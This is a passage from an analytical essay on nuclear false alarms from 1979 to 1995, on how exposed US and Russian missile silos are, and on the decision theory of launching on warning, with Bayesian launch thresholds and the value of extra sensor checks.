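The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives a longer time, eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment, perhaps because it starts counting earlier or stops later.

The alarm was convincing at first partly because several command posts received it at the same time, which made a local glitch seem unlikely (Wright 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). But all their displays drew on the same NORAD computer, so the useful evidence was the data that had reached the command posts by a separate route.

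Accounts differ on how close the alarm came to reaching the president. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) links this story to 9 November. Gates heard it from Brzezinski, and the missile counts may have been exaggerated in retelling. If the story is broadly right, though, the contradiction that officers saw within a minute took several minutes and three phone calls to reach Brzezinski, who would have briefed the president.

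Accounts also differ on whether nuclear forces went to a higher alert. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft or other nuclear force had done so. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Ten fighters did take off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president.

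No one established exactly what had gone wrong. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but after four months of tests NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure and that the cause might be human error, computer error or both. Brown had already told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. Yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data was mistaken for real data twice more within four months. On 5 March a computer at a radar site that was not yet in service treated a simulated target as real. The next day an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia, following a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position. Officers caught both errors quickly, the second because everyone involved had received 72 hours'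 notice of the test.

### The chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The timings come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memorandum to Carter. In under two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. After six minutes its screen showed 2,020 missiles. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's screen, which had been clear, began to show 200. The duty officer there called a conference, and shortly afterwards his display showed 220 ICBMs as having already landed.

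Officers had three reasons to disbelieve the alarm. The sensors had detected nothing, and their readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's. The computer's numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce. And the command posts were receiving different numbers, which could not all be right. In *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a second memorandum to Carter, the defence secretary wrote that the command centres recognised the error in two to three minutes.

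The incident nonetheless lasted 33 minutes. The Pentagon officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to make sure that everyone knew there was no attack. But calling one obliged Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft left after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was happening. Brown did not think the bomber alert was a mistake either. Strategic Air Command took such steps even on data it knew to be ambiguous, because bombers on the ground had only minutes to escape and their engines could easily be shut down again.

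Investigators traced the error to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that passed NORAD's warnings to the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and showed no attack, and its staff could not see what they were sending out.

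The chip had already caused a six-second alarm on 28 May. After 3 June, technicians installed a program to stop the error, but it failed on 6 June, when screens at one command post showed 2,000 missiles and screens at another showed six. Strategic Air Command started its aircraft engines again. This time NORAD reported within about two minutes that it had no confidence in the displays. NORAD then moved to a backup computer, began to monitor its outgoing messages and stopped using the attack message format to test its lines. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

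Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war, because people had correctly overruled the machines. But officials from GAO, Congress's audit office, testified in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators have the stronger case on whether anyone nearly launched missiles, since no sensor supported the alarm. GAO's worry applies better to the precautions, because an opponent can see aircraft with their engines running. Journalists at the time asked whether an American alert could start a Soviet one, and a Pentagon official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good.

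After the June alarms, Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause officers to ignore a real one. Every false alarm lowers the likelihood ratio that a sensible officer assigns to the next one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers, who had been so quick to spot bad data, could have handled a real attack that began with bad data.

### Real objects

Some false alarms begin with a real object. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, two days after launch under attack entered the American war plan, one of three radars on the West Coast indicated that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described joining the call from the White House and hearing NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, with four or five minutes left. The rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to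 call a higher conference, which would have brought in Brzezinski and Brown. He considered it but did not, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom wrote that he could have connected the president instantly, but that the president would have had only uncertain data on which nobody could have based a confident decision.

"High confidence in the system" can easily mislead a listener, because it means that the radar is working and has tracked something. It is a statement about the likelihood ratio, but the person on the phone may take it as the probability of an attack. A few weeks earlier, another radar had accurately reported a track with high confidence, but the object was space debris falling out of orbit. Debris was also the first suspected cause of the October alarm. Two days after that alarm, Odom's *Causes of False Warning of SLBM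 Launch* (1979) reported that further investigation had made debris look less probable. A year later, Hart and Goldwater nevertheless attributed the alarm to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit.

In March 1980, Soviet forces fired several missiles from the Kuril Islands during training, and computers first calculated that one of them might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, wrote that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when it was clear that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. A second type of sensor would have made this alarm worse by confirming that the launches had happened. Only the trajectory could show whether a missile was headed for North America, and measuring it takes time.

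### September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the command centre for the Soviet Union's warning satellites registered a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it registered several, which was enough for a "missile attack" warning. The warning went automatically to the early-warning army's command centre and, it seems, on to the General Staff. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and it did not confirm the launches. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false.

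Petrov's reasons, as he later described them, correspond closely to the parts of Bayes' rule. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year, so the prior odds were low. He thought an American attack would involve more than a handful of missiles, so this signal was improbable if the attack was real. The satellite system had entered service nine months before and had given false alarms, so the signal was fairly probable if there was no attack. The second reason is the weakest, because a few missiles might have been enough to kill the Soviet leaders, and Soviet planners feared such a strike.

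A commission of inquiry reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that Soviet engineers had tried to avoid this problem by choosing orbits from which the satellites would see rising missiles near the edge of the Earth, against black space. From that angle, light from clouds or snow has to pass through a lot of atmosphere to reach the sensor.

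The timing of the alarm supports the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Since 1981 the KGB's main objective had been "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike, as its chief, Yuri Andropov, put it in a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018). By the autumn of 1983 Andropov led the Soviet Union, and some senior officials feared that NATO would use an exercise as cover for an attack. Even before an alarm, leaders with that fear might have put the odds of an attack much higher than Petrov did.

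Podvig disagrees with the popular version because of what he thinks would have happened after a wrong report from Petrov. Alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity, and he finds no sign that anyone there was preparing to treat this one as real. He thinks officers would probably have recognised the error in any case. Even if they had not, the Soviet command network was physically unable to transmit a launch order in peacetime. The General Staff's duty officer would first have set up a conference call with the political and military leadership, which could have issued a "preliminary command" that made it possible to send a launch order but did not launch anything. The General Staff would then have waited for the explosions that Soviet procedure normally required before a launch, and in September 1983 there would have been none.

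### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists in northern Norway launched a Black Brant XII research rocket towards the North Pole, to a height of around 1,500 kilometres. A Russian radar on the Kola Peninsula detected it, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal that connects the president to the military leadership. Many accounts repeat this claim, including Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019).

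Podvig thinks Russia's leaders probably did not confer over their nuclear command terminals when Norway launched a research rocket in 1995. No informed source without a stake in the story has confirmed that the terminals were active that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the next day. A Russian news agency also reported that missile defences had shot the rocket down, though the region had none, and withdrew the story within about an hour. Even if the leaders did confer, they could only have issued the preliminary command, and no account claims that they issued it.

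Like the Kuril missiles, the rocket was a real object, and a second sensor could have confirmed it. Norway had announced the launch in a notice that would have ended the alarm, but the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators, who were looking at a much larger rocket than any they had seen from that site. Podvig gives no time for the end of the alarm, so it is impossible to say how many minutes remained.

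Podvig's reassessment of these two alarms is persuasive, but it depends on the procedure working as he describes. He acknowledges that there are almost no documents and that most of what historians know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The preliminary command also carried some risk. It allowed a reserve command post to order a launch if the post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff, and Podvig thinks the threshold for issuing the command was not especially high. A false alarm alone would still not have led to a launch this way, because the explosions had to be real.

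Podvig has sounded more worried in the past. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) warned that the decay of Russia's warning radars and satellites was raising the risk of accidental nuclear war. That warning is compatible with his calmer view, because failing sensors matter much more to a country that launches on their data. He also writes that a Russian move to launch on warning would definitely make false alarms more dangerous. If Russia has adopted launch on warning, as its doctrine now allows, the alarms of 1983 and 1995 are poor guides to the next one.

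### Sound checks or luck

No false alarm has started a nuclear war, but that count alone is only weak evidence that the checks work. Suppose each of the five alarms of January 1978, November 1979, June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995 had a 1% chance of ending in war. The chance of getting through all five without war would be 95%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 59%. Avoiding war all five times is therefore only 1.6 times likelier at 1% than at 10%, which is weak evidence for the lower risk. The record is strong evidence against a 50% chance each, since the chance of avoiding war would then be only 3%.

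The details of the alarms are better evidence than their number. In the American cases of 1979 and 1980, officers had contrary data within minutes from equipment the fault had not affected, and several people at different command posts reached the same judgement without anyone having to act heroically. In the Soviet Union, the habit of doubting the equipment seems to have been well established. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty missile command centres, and all but one recognised it as a mistake. That is reassuring about mistaken orders, but the same doubt could have led commanders to disregard real orders, which the country relied on them to obey.

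Officers also seem to have been lucky that the faulty chip produced numbers that disagreed with each other, an extra clue that another fault might not give. Engineers could not reproduce the failure of November 1979, and Brown reported in July 1980 that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. In 1985 GAO found that false events had not stopped.

According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these incidents, blamed the design of the command system more than its parts. He argued that officials who blamed a chip or a tape were persuading themselves that the system was foolproof. He thought that if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if there had been serious tension, more nervous officials might have launched the bombers or done worse. A week after the November alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department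 adviser, wrote in a memorandum (State Department, 1979) that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him.

Sagan's point about tension is the most serious. In the illustration at the start of this section, a second sensor that detects nothing reduces the probability of an attack to almost zero in peacetime but leaves it at 9% in a crisis, which a leader may find hard to dismiss with minutes left. Of the five alarms, only the one in 1983 occurred during high tension, and even then Petrov did not think an attack was likely. False warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some of them at NORAD, though they remained almost unknown for many years. They are a better test of the checks under pressure, but American war plans did not yet include an option to launch on warning.

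## What a country loses by waiting for impact

A country that waits for impact gives up some of its ability to retaliate, because any missile still in its silo when the warheads land may be lost. Strategists sum up this case for launching on warning as "use them or lose them". How much the country gives up depends on how many silos the attack would destroy and what other weapons would survive.

### One warhead against one silo

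Analysts usually begin with the single-shot kill probability, the chance that one working warhead destroys the silo it was aimed at.

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / aiming error)²)

The lethal radius is the greatest distance from which the explosion can destroy the silo. It depends on the warhead's yield and on the silo's hardness, the blast pressure it can withstand. According to an article in Scientific American (1983), the Minuteman silos could withstand up to 2,000 pounds per square inch, more than 130 times normal air pressure.

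The aiming error is the radius of the circle around the target in which half of the warheads land, which is why the formula contains 0.5. If the lethal radius equals the aiming error, half of the warheads land close enough to destroy the target, and the formula gives 50%. The ratio is squared because warheads scatter in two dimensions, short or long as well as left or right.

If a warhead can destroy a silo from 300 metres away, its chance of doing so is 50% with an aiming error of 300 metres, 79% with 200 metres and 94% with 150 metres. Accuracy matters much more than explosive power because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. Halving the aiming error therefore helps an attacker as much as making the warhead eight times more powerful.

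### Four hundred silos

The United States has 400 missiles in silos. Suppose an attacker sends two warheads at each, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target. A silo has a 20% chance of surviving one warhead and a 4% chance of surviving both.

400 × 0.2² = 16

Some warheads fail to reach the target or to explode. If only 85% of warheads work, the chance that a given warhead destroys its silo falls to 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, and more silos survive.

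400 × 0.32² = 41

| Warheads per silo | Warheads used | Missiles left if every warhead works | Missiles left if 85% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 80 | 128 |
| 2 | 800 | 16 | 41 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 3 | 13 |

Each extra round of 400 warheads destroys fewer missiles. With 85% reliability, the first round destroys 272, the second 87 and the third 28. Each Minuteman carries a single warhead, so an attacker who sends 800 warheads uses more than two for every one it destroys. According to the Hudson Institute's *Why Pentagon Needs New ICBM Force*, Dennis Evans and Jonathan Schwalbe calculated in 2018 that Russia would need some 1,200 warheads to destroy the silos and their launch centres. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side to deploy 1,550 warheads, so the attack would have taken over three-quarters of Russia's limit.

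The calculation multiplies the two warheads' chances of failure, which is correct only if the failures are independent. At least three things could make them dependent.

- The first explosion may disable the second warhead, which strategists call fratricide. If this always happened, the second warhead would be useful only where the first had failed to explode, and 87 missiles would survive instead of 41.
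- All the warheads may share an aiming error. No country has fired an ICBM over the Arctic at a real target, so a small mistake about gravity or guidance along that route could push every warhead off in the same direction. If it cut the kill chance from 80% to 50%, 132 missiles would survive. The attacker would not find out until the attack was over.
- The attacker may notice failures and make up for them. If a missile fails at launch, its crews can reprogram another to take over its targets. Replacing every failed warhead would take about 140 spares and bring the number of survivors back down to 16. But an attacker cannot see failures late in the flight soon enough to do this, so the real gain would be smaller.

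A disarming strike works only if nearly everything goes right, so the attacker has to worry about fratricide and shared errors, but the defender has to consider that the strike might succeed anyway.

### A simulated Russian attack

In *Launch Under Attack*, a 2023 article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, Natalie Montoya and R. Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used published data on missile accuracy and silo hardness to simulate four Russian attacks, each 10,000 times. The first three attacks used one, two and three warheads per silo. The fourth used every ballistic missile Russia had deployed on land and at sea, putting three warheads on 214 silos and four on the other 186. Montoya and Kemp assumed that no Russian missile or warhead failed and that no explosion disturbed another warhead, which favours the attacker. They did account for the limit on how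 far apart the warheads from one missile can land.

One warhead per silo left 205 missiles, give or take nine. The all-out attack left 102, with the same margin.

The result for the smaller attack implies that a Russian warhead has about a 49% chance of destroying a silo, far below the 80% in the illustration above. If 15% of the warheads also failed, about 234 missiles would survive. In the all-out attack, 102 missiles survive, but only 42 would if every warhead had a 49% chance and the chances were independent. Presumably many of the additional warheads are less accurate or less powerful than the first 400, and the limit on spreading them means some of the others are wasted.

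The margin of nine covers the spread of the simulated results but not errors in the published data, which could matter more. *ICBM vulnerability*, an earlier article in the American Journal of Physics, predicted that American silos would "certainly be vulnerable" by the mid-1990s. Russia has far fewer warheads than the Soviet Union had, which explains some of the difference, but assumptions about accuracy probably explain much of it too. An estimate of 100 to 200 survivors is reasonable for the present Russian force, but it is not a guaranteed minimum.

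Montoya and Kemp then counted the targets that the surviving missiles would have to hit. They listed 138 in Russia's nuclear forces: 126 silos, seven bases for mobile missiles, three bomber bases and two submarine bases. If each silo is one aim point, each base is two, and each aim point needs two warheads, hitting these targets would take most of the American silo force.

(126 + 12 × 2) × 2 = 300

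That leaves 100 of the 400 missiles for everything else, such as leadership and industry. After an all-out Russian attack, the silos and bases would no longer be worth hitting, and the 102 surviving missiles could cover the targets assigned to those 100. By this reckoning, the United States loses almost nothing by waiting. Falcone and colleagues concluded that this result weakens the main reason for the American policy.

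The match is close because Russia fires everything in the all-out attack. In the smaller attack, it would use 400 of those roughly 1,390 warheads and keep the rest. The 205 surviving American missiles would be enough for the 100 other targets, but not for the remaining Russian missiles as well.

However, launching early might not do much better against those remaining missiles. American ICBMs take about half an hour to reach Russia, and Russian commanders who had just started a nuclear war would be watching for them. They could fire their remaining silo missiles before the American warheads arrived. Odom raised a similar objection in 1979, that the American missiles would be aimed at empty silos.

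### Submarines and bombers

Silo missiles are a minority of the American force. In *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) count 14 ballistic missile submarines with about 90 warheads each, and say eight to ten are usually at sea. They think four or five of those at sea are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas, and that the others could be ready within hours or days. The Air Force keeps about 300 more nuclear weapons at bomber bases.

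US bombers have not stood daily nuclear alert since 1991, and crews would have to fetch the weapons from storage and load them. A surprise attack would probably destroy most of the bombers. With several days' notice in a crisis, the Air Force could load and disperse them.

The next table assumes that 41 silo missiles survive, which is much worse for the United States than Montoya and Kemp's result. In every row the United States loses 359 warheads by waiting, but the share of its total that this represents varies widely from row to row.

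| Forces able to retaliate | Warheads if the silo missiles launch at once | Warheads after waiting | Share lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles alone | 400 | 41 | 90% |
| With four submarines on hard alert | 760 | 401 | 47% |
| With eight submarines at sea | 1,120 | 761 | 32% |
| With eight submarines and 300 bomber weapons | 1,420 | 1,061 | 25% |

If the aim is to inflict unacceptable damage, 761 warheads will do it as surely as 1,120. Most submarine warheads have a yield of 90 kilotons, about six times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and some are much more powerful.

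Planners who want to destroy Russian silos have more to lose by waiting, but submarines can now do some of that work, which was once thought to require ICBMs. The Navy credits its current Trident missile with "hard target kill capability", and *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) describes American submarine missiles as accurate enough, in theory, for a first strike.

The comparison depends on the submarines staying hidden. In War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, a reply to Montoya and Kemp, Adam Lowther and Derek Williams doubt that they will. They point to underwater drones, better sonar and faster analysis of satellite data, and note that an enemy could sink a submarine with a conventional torpedo. Montoya and Kemp answer that there is no evidence that submarines are becoming vulnerable, and that the United States could bring back launch under attack if they did.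 Chambers and colleagues, who support keeping the prompt option, also judged submarines on patrol highly survivable with current technology. On present evidence, the row with eight submarines is the best guide to a surprise attack.

### Countries that depend on their silos

A country with few submarines can lose a larger share of its warheads by waiting. Imagine a state with 100 single-warhead missiles in silos and one submarine at sea with 40 warheads. An opponent sends 200 warheads at the silos, each with the same 68% chance of destroying its target. About ten missiles survive. The state would have 140 warheads if it launched at once and 50 if it waited, a loss of 64%. If the opponent destroys the submarine in port, waiting leaves the state with ten of its 100 silo-based warheads.

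Missile defences make the comparison worse for a country that waits. If the opponent can shoot down 40 warheads and the submarine is at sea, 100 warheads would get through after a prompt launch but only ten after waiting. A defence that could hardly affect a full attack might stop most of a weakened one. Kristensen and colleagues write in *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* that Russian leaders have long been convinced that American missile defence is a real future risk to Russia's ability to retaliate.

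Russia's silos are also more attractive targets than American ones because most Russian ballistic missiles carry several warheads. By the same arithmetic, 252 warheads aimed at Russia's 126 silos would leave about 13 missiles. If each silo missile carried four warheads, the attack would use 252 warheads to destroy about 450. An attack on the single-warhead Minutemen would use more warheads than it destroyed.

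Besides its silos, Russia relies on mobile missiles that can leave their bases and hide. *The Standstill Conundrum* points out that governments can communicate more easily with forces on land than with submerged submarines. How much Russia would lose by waiting therefore depends on how many mobile launchers and submarines have left their bases, which can change within days in a crisis.

China has built three new silo fields. More silos force an attacker to use more warheads, so a large field may protect a country even if it never launches on warning. But if an opponent has enough warheads to cover every silo, the pressure to launch early returns. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, so it has no silo missiles to lose.

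### The case for prompt launch

Chambers and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, describe three circumstances in which a president might benefit from being able to use nuclear weapons quickly.

One circumstance is a regional war in which an opponent has already used a nuclear weapon. Russia might do so in the Baltic states, for example, hoping that NATO would hesitate or split. A prompt American nuclear response might persuade the opponent not to fire again and stop it from consolidating its gains while allied support weakened. They considered this the most likely circumstance. The president would have hours or days to decide.

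Another case is an attempt to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before it uses them. The most likely target is North Korea, whose small arsenal the United States might decide to attack if it could not rely on conventional strikes and missile defence. Such an attack could not completely succeed against Russia or China, because too many of their weapons would survive. The United States might still strike some of those weapons or, after losing millions of people, try to destroy as many of the remaining ones as it could. It might have only minutes to act if there were clear signs of an imminent launch, but the intelligence would often be ambiguous.

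The remaining circumstance is an attack on American nuclear forces or their command system, which could leave the president only minutes to use weapons before losing them. According to the study, this is the least likely of the three and the most dangerous. It might happen late in a nuclear conflict, if Russian leaders decided that a much larger exchange was inevitable and that it was better to strike first.

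Only this last case requires a launch before impact. A president who had ruled out launching on warning could still order a strike soon after a nuclear attack on an ally. The other two cases are good reasons to keep some weapons ready rather than take the whole force off alert, but they give little support to firing silo missiles on a warning.

### Whether the option deters an attack

Chambers and colleagues argue that the ability to launch before impact deters a disarming attack in two ways. The attacker might hit empty silos, and it cannot count on having time after the attack to persuade the president to back down, because the president might already have launched hundreds of warheads in response.

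Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, also stresses the risk of hitting empty silos. He was answering the physicist Frank von Hippel, who had written that the main advantage of launch under attack is its low cost. Von Hippel had also claimed that no system guards against a mistaken or unauthorised launch. Costlow disagreed, noting that launch centres can send orders to block a launch and that the missiles have manual locks. Those safeguards help if a missile starts to launch by accident or a crew acts without authority, but they would not stop a valid order from a president who believed a false alarm.

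Hustus writes that an attack on the silos would take "at least 500 nuclear weapons", an unmistakable commitment to total war. But most of those weapons would be needed because of the number of silos, even if the United States always waited for impact. Lowther and Williams offer a better reason why alert missiles raise the number. If the missiles were not ready to launch, they argue, Russia could fire one wave, use satellites to see which silos had survived, and attack only those again.

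If each warhead has a 68% chance of destroying a missile, a first wave of 400 leaves 128 missiles, and a second wave of 128 leaves 41. The attacker uses 528 warheads instead of 800 for the same result. This works only if the surviving missiles stay in their silos between the waves. A country could wait for the first explosions and still have its missiles ready to fire before the second wave, so this is a much stronger argument against taking missiles off alert than against waiting for impact.

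Lowther and Williams reply that the only way to show a commitment to waiting is to take the missiles off alert. Phillips, in *No Launch on Warning*, a paper for the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argues that changing the standing orders is enough. The missiles would stay ready, but nobody would be allowed to launch them until a nuclear detonation had been reported. This would remove the danger of launching on a false alarm, but an opponent could not verify the new orders. That may help deterrence, since an attacker would still have to allow for the possibility that the missiles would be launched before its warheads arrived.

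Montoya and Kemp argue that launch under attack adds nothing to deterrence, which they say depends on how likely the United States is to retaliate and how much damage it would do. In their view, the United States would retaliate against a real attack even if it waited for impact, and would have enough weapons left to deter one, so the option makes a launch more likely only when the alarm is false.

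This argument is persuasive if retaliation after a real attack is certain. Chambers and colleagues do not assume this, because an attacker might hope that the president would give in or that no president would be left. The disagreement is mainly about an attacker who would risk retaliation by 761 warheads but not by 1,120, or who thinks that a delay would weaken the president's resolve. It is hard to imagine a leader who cares about that difference in warheads. It is more plausible that a president would not retaliate at all, though nobody has a good way to estimate the probability. Formal models of an opponent's response can clarify the logic but cannot provide that estimate.

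### If the command system fails

A missile that survives is useful only if someone can order its launch and the order reaches a crew. If the United States has 761 warheads left after an attack, but there is a 30% chance that the attack has cut off everyone with authority to use them, the attacker has a 30% chance of facing no organised retaliation. The silo calculations leave out this risk, which is the strongest reason for ordering a launch before impact.

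Besides the vulnerability of the missiles, Phillips cites the fear that the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion would prevent retaliation as a second reason for launching on warning. He writes that high-altitude nuclear tests around 1960 disrupted radio communications each time through this pulse. Submarines are the weapons most likely to survive, but they are among the hardest to reach with an order. The silo force has 45 launch centres on the ground, roughly one for every ten silos, and an airborne backup.

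Lowther and Williams think Russia would begin an attack by trying to disable American warning satellites and by using cyber attacks and sabotage against the command system. Cruise missiles, which would not need nuclear warheads, might then strike radars, bombers on the ground and submarines in port, while ICBMs concentrated on the silos.

In that attack the president would have more reason to launch early, but much worse evidence. Montoya and Kemp point out that without satellites the United States could not meet its own requirement that two kinds of sensor agree. Radar alone would leave less time, and officials would also have to judge whether the satellites had failed, Russia had attacked them, or someone else was trying to cause confusion. Launch on warning would therefore be least dependable in the attack where the country would lose the most by waiting. A command system that can survive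 an attack, which Chambers and colleagues also recommend, reduces what the country loses by waiting without depending on the sensors.

### Larger arsenals after New START

Chambers and colleagues opposed giving up the option to launch promptly. The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review and a bipartisan commission led by the former defence secretaries William Perry and James Schlesinger had both opposed taking the ICBMs off alert, and Chambers and colleagues agreed. In 2019, they saw no improvement that would justify a different answer, and thought that the risk of miscalculation and the security environment were both getting worse.

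New START expired in February 2026. Knox (2026) estimated in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that the United States and Russia could each field hundreds of additional warheads within weeks, and that their deployed forces could double within a few years. An attack on the silos with 800 warheads would use about half of a Russian force at the old limit of 1,550, but only about a quarter of one twice that size, so Russia would still have a large reserve. This is the strongest point in Lowther and Williams's reply, because Montoya and Kemp's comparison of missiles and targets works best when the attack would leave Russia with no reserve.

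The loss also depends on where the United States deploys its warheads. It has enough to put 800 on its ICBMs instead of 400, and a congressionally mandated commission recommended in 2023 that it deploy multiple warheads on them. With two on each missile, the same attack would still leave 41 missiles, but waiting would mean losing 718 warheads instead of 359, and the attacker would destroy almost one warhead for each one it used. Adding warheads to submarines instead would increase the surviving force without giving the president a new reason to hurry.

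## When waiting is worth more than launching

A president has to weigh the loss from waiting against the harm of launching on a false alarm, and consider how likely each mistake is. Decision theory combines these into the launch threshold and also puts a value on a few more minutes of evidence.

### The launch threshold

Let C be the harm of launching on a false alarm, and let G be the harm of waiting if the attack is real. C is how much worse a nuclear war is than no war. G is only how much worse it is to retaliate with the surviving forces than with all of them, because the warheads land whatever the president does. Launching at a real attack and waiting out a false alarm both count as zero harm, since in each case the president chose correctly.

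Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Launching is a mistake only if the alarm is false, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C. Waiting is a mistake only if the attack is real, so its expected loss is p × G. Launching is better when

(1 − p) × C < p × G

which is the same as

p > C / (C + G)

The right-hand side is the launch threshold. Nobody has measured C or G, so the numbers in this section are illustrative and in arbitrary units. If C is 1,000 and G is 10, the threshold is 1,000 / 1,010, or 99%. If G is 200, it is 1,000 / 1,200, or 83%.

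| Cost of waiting (G) | Launch threshold | The same threshold as odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1,000 to 1 |
| 10 | 99% | 100 to 1 |
| 200 | 83% | 5 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 1 to 1 |

To justify launching on an even chance that an attack is under way, a president would have to believe that losing part of the retaliation is as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. That belief is very hard to defend, so a better-than-even chance of attack is a poor reason to launch.

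Expressed as odds, the threshold is C divided by G. Multiplying it by the odds against an attack before the alarm gives the likelihood ratio the evidence must reach. In a crisis with prior odds of 1 to 100, the required ratio is 500 if G is 200 and 10,000 if G is 10. The two independent sensors described earlier have a combined ratio of 99,000, which is enough in both cases. In peacetime, with prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000, the required ratio is at least 5 million, far more than the same two sensors provide.

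In *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, Standley, Nuño and Sharpe derived a test of this kind for acting on a warning of attack. They estimated the prior probability from wars between states since 1816, and got an 8.8% chance each year that someone would attack NATO. Spread evenly over the year, that is about 1 in 200,000 for any half hour. Their data came almost entirely from conventional wars, and they measured harm in combat deaths, which leaves out most of the people a nuclear war would kill. Their prior is useful mainly as a sign of how unlikely a disarming attack is on an ordinary day.

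The same formula explains why officers take some precautions on weak evidence. If starting bomber engines on a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, and saving the bombers from a real attack brings 50 units of benefit, the threshold is 1 / 51, or about 2%. By this reasoning, Strategic Air Command was right to start its bombers' engines in June 1980 on data it knew to be ambiguous. The threshold for launching missiles is much higher because nobody can call them back.

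### What one more check is worth

Suppose a leader in a crisis has an alarm from one sensor and puts the probability of a real attack at 91% (odds of 10 to 1). A radar report is due in a few minutes. The radar confirms a real attack 99% of the time and wrongly confirms a false alarm 1% of the time.

Take a country with vulnerable missiles, so that G is 200. If the leader has to choose without the radar, the expected losses are:

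launch: 1/11 × 1,000 = 90.9

wait: 10/11 × 200 = 181.8

Launching is better, with an expected loss of 90.9. If the leader can wait for the radar, the best plan is to launch if it confirms the attack and ride out the alarm if it does not. This plan fails if the radar misses a real attack or confirms a false one:

10/11 × 0.01 × 200 = 1.8

1/11 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.9

The expected loss falls to 2.7, so the radar report is worth about 88. The table shows the same calculation for a country whose forces would mostly survive.

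| Expected loss | G = 200 | G = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Wait, without a check | 181.8 | 9.1 |
| Better of the two | 90.9 (launch) | 9.1 (wait) |
| Act on the radar report | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Value of the report | 88.2 | 8.1 |

The radar report is worth eleven times as much to the leader with vulnerable missiles as to the leader with survivable forces. Without it, the leader with vulnerable missiles launches and accepts a one in eleven chance of starting a war by mistake. The leader with survivable forces would wait in any case, and gains only the chance to fire some extra missiles if the attack is real. If the deadline for launching comes before the report, both leaders lose its value, so a short deadline does much more harm to the leader with vulnerable missiles.

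A check is worth nothing if no result could change the decision. In the peacetime illustration, one alarm gives a 0.1% probability of attack, and a second sensor that agrees raises it only to 9%, so either leader should wait whatever the second sensor shows. Evidence is most valuable to a leader who is exactly at the threshold. With G at 200 and a belief of 83%, the radar report would be worth 163.

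The value of the radar report also depends on the radar being independent of the first sensor. If half of all false alarms come from a fault that affects both, the report is worth about 43 to the leader with vulnerable missiles instead of 88. It is worth nothing to the leader with survivable forces, who would wait even if the radar confirmed the alarm. Confirmation would raise the probability of a real attack to only 95%, below that leader's 99% threshold for launching.

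### Evidence that is still arriving

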